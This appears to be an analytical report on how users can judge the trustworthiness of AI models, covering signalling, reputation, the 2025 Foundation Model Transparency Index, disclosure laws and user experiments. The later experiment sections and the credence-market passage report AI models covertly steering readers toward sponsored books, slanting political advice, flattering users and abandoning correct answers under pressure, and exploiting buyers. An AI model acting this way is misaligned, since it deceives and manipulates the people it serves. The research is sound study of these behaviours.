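Suppose a reputation for trustworthiness is worth £10 million to a developer. If passing a certification exam costs £2 million with a good model and £15 million with a bad one, only the developer with the good model will apply. If the bad model could pass for £6 million, both developers would apply, and the certificate would not help users tell the models apart. A certificate can also lose its value as the market grows. Once the reputation is worth £20 million, a developer can profit by spending £15 million to get a bad model through the exam.

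By this standard a system card is a weak signal. A careless developer can write one as easily as a careful developer can, and perhaps more easily, since there are fewer tests to describe. A developer can also choose which true results to include. The card becomes more informative if outsiders can check its claims and developers are penalized for false ones. Mittal suggests that a claim about reliability should name the test, the date, the number of cases and the model version, because a developer that exaggerates cannot easily imitate a result that others can repeat.

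Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, lets anyone with the necessary computers test the model. That should deter a developer from publishing if it knows of a fault outsiders would find. But the developer of an excellent model may lose more by publishing than the developer of a poor one, because competitors gain more by copying it, so secret weights are not much evidence against a model. Open weights also do not reveal the training data, and outsiders could miss a hidden fault that the developer also missed. The clearest benefit of open weights to users is that someone who runs her own copy decides when it changes, so an update can't restart her count of fault-free conversations without her knowledge.

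A warranty comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. Suppose a developer promises customers £100 for every harmful error. The promise costs an average of £1 per conversation if the model fails 1% of the time and £2 if it fails 2% of the time. If customers will pay £1.50 more per conversation for a model they believe is better, only the better model's developer can afford the promise. But if customers recognise and prove only one error in five, the costs fall to 20p and 40p, and both developers can afford it. Raising the payment to £500 would restore the original costs, but it could attract false claims, and developers would still pay nothing for errors that nobody recognises.

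Submitting to an audit can be a strong signal if the auditor chooses the tests, examines the version that customers use and publishes bad results as well as good ones. If developers can hide failures, a published pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose 90% of trustworthy models and 20% of the others pass a test, and developers can try five times with different auditors and publish only a success. If the attempts are independent, nearly every trustworthy model will pass at least once, but so will 67% of the others. A published pass then raises the probability that a model is trustworthy from 50% to 60%, compared with 82% for a single attempt.

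### Reviews, reputation and expert users

Markets have other ways of dealing with hidden quality. Users can pool their experience, sellers have reputations to protect, and experts can judge things that other customers cannot.

Pooling users' experience removes the problem of small samples. If 10,000 people each had 300 conversations without a failure with the same version of a model and recorded them in one place, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall from 1% to one in a million. Pooling also helps when users miss some failures, as long as they miss the same share for every model. If the shares differ, pooling can mislead. Suppose one model fails in 1% of conversations and its users notice half of the failures, while a second fails in 2% but its users notice only a fifth because it flatters them. The reviews will show failure rates of 0.5% and 0.4%, so the worse model will look better,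 and more reviews will only make readers more confident in the wrong ranking.

Reputation works through the fear of losing future business. Mittal estimates what a seller loses by exaggerating as roughly

δ / (1 − δ) × p × g

where p is the chance in each period that someone catches the exaggeration, g is the gain per period from being believed, and δ is how much the seller values the next period relative to this one. For a fairly patient seller with δ = 0.9, the expected loss exceeds one period's gain only if p is above about 11%. Customers can easily reach that level with computer code that crashes. With medical advice whose harm is rare or slow to appear, p may be close to zero, and then even a very patient seller has little to fear.

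Reputation is also a weaker check on sellers with less to lose, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the market for language models increasingly includes small providers of this kind. A well-known name doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the paper's examples of deception in other markets include carmakers that falsified emissions data.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter measured the effect of reputation in a laboratory market for credence goods. Sellers knew whether each buyer had a small problem or a big one, and could save money by giving a cheap treatment that solved only small problems. Erlei and Meub (2026) reproduce the main figures in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, undertreatment fell from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%, so reputation helped, but both kinds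 of cheating remained common. When buyers could also see which treatment they had received, undertreatment fell to 36%. These buyers could tell from their earnings whether a treatment had worked. The woman with the painkiller may never learn that, so reputation alone would probably protect her less.

Expert users can help everyone else if developers have to satisfy them to stay in business. Doctors who catch bad medical answers may push a developer to improve the model that patients also use. This works only if experts check, and if they get the same product as other customers. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers, many of them accepted at leading AI conferences, so even experts may not check which model is answering.

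Technical checks can let buyers inspect some credence qualities. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method for detecting a substituted model. A customer, or an auditor acting for many customers, compares a service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model, using at most a few hundred words or word fragments of output. But the tester needs a trusted copy, a provider might recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, and the service may change after passing. A match also shows only that the model is the one advertised, which may be untrustworthy.

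### Agents that advertise their own abilities

Hidden quality has recently become a problem between AI systems too. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and some agents can pass part of a task to other agents they find in a public directory. In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing contracts sends a set of clauses to another agent to summarize. The summary is well written but wrong about which party has to compensate the other, and nothing in the exchange reveals the error. The common protocols for connecting agents specify how to request a service but not how often it succeeds, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same description.

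Errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If three agents each get their part right 85% of the time and fail independently, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

Mittal proves that when descriptions cost nothing to make and nobody verifies them, they cannot separate good agents from bad ones, and providers have no reason to invest in reliability. A small simulation illustrates this with providers that are right either 55% or 92% of the time. Without verification, the share of providers that invested in reliability fell from half to nearly zero. With checks that made exaggeration cost 1.5 times what it gained, the share settled at 58%. The simulation contained no language models, and its assumptions largely determined its results, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how real markets behave.

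The proposed remedies combine signals, tests and reputation. Providers would publish reliability figures with an expiry date, callers would set tasks whose answers they already know, and evidence gathered before a change of model would no longer count. Mittal accepts that these remedies fail where nobody can check the answers or where providers can escape a bad reputation by changing their name. They also work less well against honest mistakes, such as an agent unintentionally misdescribing its abilities.

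Letting an agent choose for them may not solve the problem for users. Erlei and Meub ran the laboratory market for credence goods with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers. Without instructions to care about the buyers, the sellers undertreated them almost every time, and the chance to build a reputation had small and inconsistent effects. The buyers chose mainly by price and kept returning to sellers despite bad results. In the single-round version, every buyer entered the market when sellers were liable for solving the problem. The simulation enforced that liability automatically, but a real customer would first have to prove that the advice was bad.

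## What developers disclose about training and testing

Developers can publish how they trained and tested a model, and some laws now require them to publish at least part of this information. Studies comparing these documents across companies show how much a determined reader could learn about a model from its developer, though an ordinary user will usually learn less.

### How the Transparency Index works

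The main study of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large, general model that companies can use to build many products, including chatbots. When the index began, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* listed consumers among the people who need transparency, because it helps consumers understand a model's limitations or seek redress for harm.

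*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed the flagship models of 13 companies against 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question about what the company discloses, and a sufficient answer earns one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as the main sources of its training data and the computing power used. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including tests of its abilities and risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including the rules on permitted use and the default system prompt.

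The researchers asked 23 developers to submit reports on themselves answering every indicator, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports from public documents for six others that they considered too important to leave out. An AI agent running on Claude 4, one of the models under assessment, helped with the search, and people checked everything it found. The remaining ten developers, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

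Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more. On average, companies updated about 19 of their answers, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points.

### What the 13 companies disclosed

The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, and the range was very wide.

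| Company | Model | Open weights | Who drafted the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Researchers | 32 |
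| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Researchers | 14 |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. Eight of the 13 earned none, so they did not disclose even the size of the data or its mix of languages. Companies also disclosed little about how much people use the models and for what (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' impact (29%).

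Companies published more about testing than about training, but rarely enough for anyone to check the results. Twelve of the 13 companies released results from tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions may score well from memory.

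Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish less about risks than about abilities because good ability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the developer.

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and test results before it buys. Wan and colleagues suggest that consumers are less able to use such information, so developers have less reason to provide it. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all scored below 50.

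### Whether disclosure has declined

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Neither change compares like with like.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers compiled all the reports themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to write them. The companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

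For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators. Of the 100, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. Many were also stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but to earn it now, the company must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies in the index also changed. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell six points, from about 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the overall average. Four companies that entered the index for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, which pulled the overall average down.

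Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised the issue. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. But IBM's score on the index rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16.

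No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. In October 2026, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still reported the 2025 scores. Those scores describe the companies' flagship models of May 2025, and most people now use newer ones.

### What a score says about a model

As Exame points out, the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. The scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough to earn the point. They do not audit it, so a detailed but false answer could also earn the point. On some indicators, a company can earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

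The score is only loosely connected to the model. During the response period, companies gained nearly 10 points in a few weeks of correspondence while the assessed models stayed the same. Scores also depend on how much work a company puts in. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Part of this gap is probably because secretive companies are less willing to write a report, but companies that write their own can also disclose things no outsider could have found.

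A high score could still be indirect evidence that a model is trustworthy, if careful developers tend to be open. The index has no independent measure of trustworthiness to check this against.

Other rankings can give a very different impression. Business Today's *Google tops AI trust rankings, OpenAI and Anthropic struggles to keep up* reports a list by the website Cybernews that gives Google 100 out of 100 for transparency, compared with 41 in the Stanford index. The list ranks Google first for overall trustworthiness, OpenAI 22nd and Anthropic 70th, although Anthropic scored highest of the three for transparency in the Stanford index. The two rankings cover different things, but someone who saw only one would have no way of knowing that.

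Open weights are not a reliable sign of disclosure either. The five developers with open models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, and their models are far more widely known. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

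### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly the same as foundation models. Every provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, has written a template for the summary. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but the Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

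The public never sees most of the other documents that the Act requires. Providers have to give them to the authorities or to businesses that build on the model. A voluntary code of practice encourages providers to consider publishing more.

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories:

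- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points they contain
- what types of data these are
- whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
- whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why
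- the period over which it collected the data
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

Neither the European summary nor the Californian one covers test results. A second Californian law, SB 53, does, but only for catastrophic risks, which it defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't cover harms such as bad advice about a painkiller. The law applies to developers of models that take an exceptional amount of computing power to train. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, which should make developers' claims about them somewhat more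 believable.

### The missing European summaries

In March 2026, seven months after the European duty took effect, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find only five published summaries. They graded these using a framework they had built from existing standards for documentation and quality management, and four passed. Swiss AI's summary for its Apertus model was the best, and Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM model also passed. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

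Blankvoort and colleagues found no training data summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which the researchers consider far short of what the law requires. They suspect companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but nobody could enforce it. They also argue that if small teams can produce a good summary, rich companies can too.

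Five summaries are too few to say how good such documents usually are, and most came from developers who already favoured openness. The absence of the leading companies is the more important finding, because most people use their models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information soon after it gained its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the Office. A company without a summary could have avoided such a request by joining the talks, so the requests do not show whether OpenAI, Google or xAI had published a summary since March.

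The AI Office can request information from a developer first, then evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. One industry executive, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, though about safety incidents.

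Members of the public have little power to speed this up. The AI Office's online complaint tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, which include the training summary. Businesses that build on a model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and employees and others with inside knowledge can report a provider anonymously. Neither option is open to someone who only uses a chatbot and wants to know why its developer has published no summary.

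Even a good summary would not show that a model is trustworthy. SmolLM3, from the same family as one of the models that passed, was among the sycophantic models in Yang and colleagues' study. But its developer's openness helped make that study possible, so users benefit from it indirectly.

### What a list of datasets leaves out

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that current laws require the wrong disclosures. A list of what went into a dataset does not explain why the developer included it, and in his view accountability depends on the reasons. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages for training. Outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. People also decide how to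 label examples and which data to discard. According to Orr, the documents that companies publish afterwards make a series of improvised decisions look orderly, so readers cannot see that those decisions could have been different.

He also finds the existing disclosures vague. OpenAI's statement under AB 2013 mentions publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Almost any large developer could write the same, so the statement is very weak evidence that its models are trustworthy.

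Orr is mainly concerned with copyright holders, privacy and groups that AI systems may harm, but his point also applies to ordinary users. Two developers could list the same datasets and still produce very different assistants, because they chose different examples for fine-tuning or rewarded different answers in the last stage of training. A user could not tell from the list why one assistant agrees with her when she is wrong about her medicine.

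Still, the contents of a dataset can matter a great deal. A patient would want to know that her AI medical assistant had learned from a forum of non-experts, whatever the developer's reasons for using it. Waight and colleagues could measure the share of state-coordinated media in CulturaX because the dataset is open. Published reasons would have their own weakness, because the developer would write them, probably afterward, and could make them as tidy as its lists of data. Under AB 2013, developers must already say why they cleaned or altered their data, and a company can answer in one bland sentence.

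### The trade-secret defence

Developers give several reasons for withholding information, and the most common is that disclosure would help their competitors. In the 2025 index, Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30 and gave more specific reasons for some. It argued that others could work out its methods from the amount of computing power used in training, combined with details of the model's design and data. For training data, it also cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it.

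xAI has taken the argument to court. It claims that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and Orr reports that xAI is appealing.

The defence is partly convincing, because training methods cost much more to develop than to copy. The poisoning risk is also plausible, since a small amount of false text corrupted the medical models in Alber and colleagues' experiment. IBM and Writer disclosed their computing power and costs, which shows that a company can do so and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it may have had less to protect than the developers of the largest models.

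Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason besides competition to keep quiet about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. When a company won't disclose its training data, outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is protecting an invention or trying to avoid a lawsuit.

The case for commercial secrecy is weakest for the information that users need most. A competitor could learn little about how to build a model from how often it gives dangerous advice on medicines. Publishing the exact test questions might spoil the test, because developers could train on them, but a company can publish the result and describe the method without the questions. Developers can show genuine secrets to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

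### Which disclosures a user could act on

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should decide who a report is for, and what decision it should help them make, before choosing what to include. They borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting, where information is material if omitting or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. A benchmark score may be material to a researcher or a customer but not to an investor. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule and in a standard format, so that readers can compare companies.

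Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has published draft recommendations on disclosure. The organisation is also a client of Allison-Hope, so both Wallace and Allison-Hope have an interest in the approach. Much of their work concerns investors. They list investors, governments, civil society organisations and AI researchers as the audiences for company reports. They mention individual users only briefly, saying that users need a different kind of transparency but not what it should contain.

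Their test is easy to apply to the woman with high blood pressure, who wants to know which of two chatbots to believe about a painkiller. On a generous count, about a dozen of the 100 indicators cover things she could act on without expert help. They include the rules on permitted use, the model's change log, the system prompt, the data deletion policy, and reports of security incidents and misuse.

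Some of these would help her. A rule against relying on a chatbot for medical decisions would give her a clear reason to ring the pharmacist. She can learn from a change log that her earlier experience may no longer apply, but six of the 13 companies did not explain how they number and retire versions of their models, so she might struggle to work out which one she was using. A deletion policy would help her decide whether to mention her illness at all, but Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not disclose whether and how they remove a person's data from their training data when that person asks.

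Little of what developers disclose would help a user choose the more trustworthy chatbot. All 13 companies published a change log, terms of use and rules on permitted uses, so whether a company has these documents does not distinguish one model from another. The user would have to compare their contents, which deal more with the company's obligations than with the quality of the chatbot's answers.

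Test results look more promising, but users may find them hard to interpret. Even IBM, which has the highest score in the history of the index, reported its risk test results as a list of decimals, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, where higher is better. A user cannot tell from these whether 0.87 is good, how other models did or what the test counted as deception. IBM also labelled the figures as results for Granite 3.0, whereas the index scored Granite 3.3. An expert could look up the test and interpret the numbers for the user. Experiments could test whether lay people understand simpler versions.

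The names of outside testers might help a user, because she could look for their findings. Five companies disclosed which outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. But a tester may have examined something irrelevant to her, such as whether the model could help make a weapon.

Lists of training data would be less useful to her, with a few exceptions. For example, someone who speaks a language with little text online could learn from a breakdown of the data by language that the model was trained on very little text in that language. The amount of water or computing power used in training may matter to her as a citizen, but it has no bearing on her question about the painkiller.

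She most needs to know how often each model misses dangerous drug interactions, along with the test date and model version. A developer could satisfy all 100 of the index's indicators and comply with AB 2013, SB 53 and the European summary requirement without publishing this information.

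## Experiments in which people use models that differ in honesty

Developers rarely publish the figures that would help people choose between two chatbots, but people can still try both and judge for themselves. Several research teams have tested how much people learn about a model's honesty this way. Typically, they give a model hidden instructions, such as to promote certain products or agree with whatever the user believes, and randomly assign people to this version or a more honest one. Because the researchers know how the versions differ, they can check whether users notice, which version users trust more, and whether users act differently.

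### A chatbot with books to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied whether people notice when a chatbot is serving a seller. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book each from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but most readers did not know this.

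Some readers used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek's v3.2. The chatbot had four versions. One showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade readers to pick the sponsored books, and a third had instructions to do so without letting them notice. The fourth also tried to persuade readers, but they saw a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of those books.

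| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The search page barely raised this share, but the persuading chatbot tripled it. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded, so switching to another of the five with the same instructions would have helped readers little.

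The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because the researchers had picked them at random. The chatbot was untrustworthy because of its aims, like the holiday-booking assistant in Gabriel and colleagues' example.

Readers could not have discovered this from how much they liked their book. When the researchers offered each reader $1 instead of the book, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuading chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group, so most readers who had first kept their book kept it again.

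The experiment covered one short session and one cheap product, and the researchers asked readers not to look up the books elsewhere. People may be more careful when they buy a laptop or a pension. But a real advertiser would match its products to each customer, which could make persuasion more effective.

### How many readers noticed

After choosing a book, readers were asked whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuading chatbot said yes, as did only 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its intent. Readers who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured.

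Each reader's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Detection accuracy is the average score of all the readers in a group. For example, if eight out of ten readers report no bias, one names two sponsored books, and one names a sponsored book and an unsponsored one, their scores are eight zeros, 100% and 50%, so the group's detection accuracy is 15%.

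A low score can therefore mean that few readers noticed the bias, or that those who noticed it named the wrong books. In this experiment, low scores were mostly due to readers not noticing the bias. Readers who reported bias were 80.1% accurate with the persuading chatbot and 68.0% accurate with the one hiding its intent. The score is also lenient, because a reader who named one sponsored book and missed several others would still get 100%.

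About 10% of readers also reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally. This figure is inferred from detection accuracy, which was 3.6% across that group and 37.6% among those who reported bias. It is a rough estimate of how often people suspect a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade them, though this one did put the sponsored books first.

These figures imply that a user gets moderate evidence that a shopping chatbot is secretly persuading her if she notices bias, but learns almost nothing if she doesn't. Suppose half of all shopping chatbots secretly persuade and the other half describe products neutrally. By Bayes' rule, if she notices bias, the probability that hers is a persuading one rises from 50% to about 70%. If she notices none, it falls only to about 46%. For chatbots that hide their intent, the probabilities are 60% and 49%.

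The transcripts help explain why so few people noticed. The persuading chatbots rarely made false claims, but they praised sponsored books warmly and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added warnings to the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which techniques the chatbot used in each conversation. An honest bookseller would also be warmer about some books than others, and a customer would take this as a sign that the bookseller had listened to her, so she cannot tell from enthusiasm alone whether it reflects her tastes or a sponsor's payment.

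### What a "Sponsored" label changed

The warning and the labels raised detection accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1%. They reduced the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A real effect of about this size is still possible, because Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten points. They also recruited the labelled and unlabelled groups about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. More than half of the readers who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

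Surprisingly, detection accuracy was not close to 100% even though labels on the screen showed which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. Some readers may also have thought that promotion they had been warned about did not count as bias. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good.

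In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot on OpenAI's models that worked personalised advertisements into its replies. The 179 participants used it with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even with a disclosure on the page, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when the ads were disclosed.

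Disclosure lowered people's trust in Tang and colleagues' experiment but had little effect on what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible, because a shopper may think less of a chatbot for taking money from sponsors and still buy the book it recommends. Labels that state how good a model is may have different effects from labels that state who paid for a recommendation.

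### Political bias

People may be more alert to bias in politics than in shopping. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without knowing that there were different versions.

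In one task, participants asked the model about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and the model commented on their plans. Many moved towards the model's politics even when they held opposing views. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

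When the researchers asked afterwards, 54% of those who had used a biased version said that it was probably or definitely biased. This looks much better than the 22.3% in the book experiment, but the main results do not include how many users of the neutral version gave the same answer. Without that figure, the 54% could show that people can often recognise political bias, or it could mostly reflect a general suspicion of AI.

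Recognising the model's bias did not seem to protect people from it. Participants who called the model biased moved towards its position about as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in either task, but they warn that the sample may have been too small to detect one. Participants judged the bias only after the conversations, so their judgement may have depended on how far the model had already changed their minds.

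The evidence that knowing about AI protects people is weak. Participants rated their knowledge of AI as above or below that of the general population. Among Democrats, those who rated theirs higher changed their opinions less on conservative topics, and two differences in the budget task were borderline. With so many possible comparisons, a few such results could appear by chance. People who consider themselves knowledgeable may also differ from others in other ways, such as how firmly they hold their opinions. Fisher and colleagues suggest that education about AI could help, but testing this would require an experiment that teaches only some participants about AI.

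The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in emphasis. The conservative version emphasised safe streets and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised investing in a fairer society. As in the book experiment, most of this was not false. To notice the slant, users would have had to think of considerations the model had left out, which is hard on an unfamiliar topic.

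### The gap between accuracy and approval

A model can be dishonest by telling users what they want to hear, even if it has no product or party to promote. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether users prefer a model that does not do this. They used system prompts to create four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy first and to change its mind only for a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was told to affirm users' views and raise concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona was told never to contradict users. The "baseline" persona had no extra instructions.

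The researchers first gave all four personas standard tests. One was MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge with neutral questions. Another was based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. After the model answered each question, a simulated user repeatedly challenged it and argued for a different answer. In another test, the model judged 1,591 personal conflicts twice, once as told by each side.

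| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so they are useful for comparing personas, but a persona's two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The personas were almost equally accurate on neutral questions, but under pressure the objective persona answered most questions correctly and the hard-sycophantic one hardly any. The baseline persona was also fairly sycophantic. On a separate test of contested questions, where agreeing with the user's stated view 50% of the time would be neutral, it agreed 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona.

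Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy proposals with one of the personas. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards, participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about the model, including one that they had trusted its information and reasoning. The objective persona's average trust score was 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustments, the gap was about half a point. Participants also rated the objective persona as less respectful than each of the other three and were less satisfied with it.

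The researchers had thus made the model better, at least at standing up to pressure, and users trusted it less.

However, the participants never saw the benchmark questions. They discussed matters of opinion, where there are few correct answers for a model to abandon, so they had little chance to see the objective persona's main strength. The experiment therefore does not show that people would prefer a model after watching it get facts wrong.

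The objective persona's tone may also have lowered its ratings. It was instructed to correct people directly and skip unnecessary praise, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement.

Users did not rate the two sycophantic personas significantly differently from the baseline, but they may not have trusted all three equally. There were only about 50 people per persona, and the margin of error on the trust gap between the objective persona and the baseline was about a quarter of a point either way. A difference of that size between the baseline and a sycophantic persona could easily have gone undetected. There was no sign of a large loss of trust in the hard-sycophantic persona, which would probably have been detected.

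People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. They did not enjoy this effect, but some loss of confidence may be healthy on contested questions. The evidence for an overall difference between the personas was borderline.

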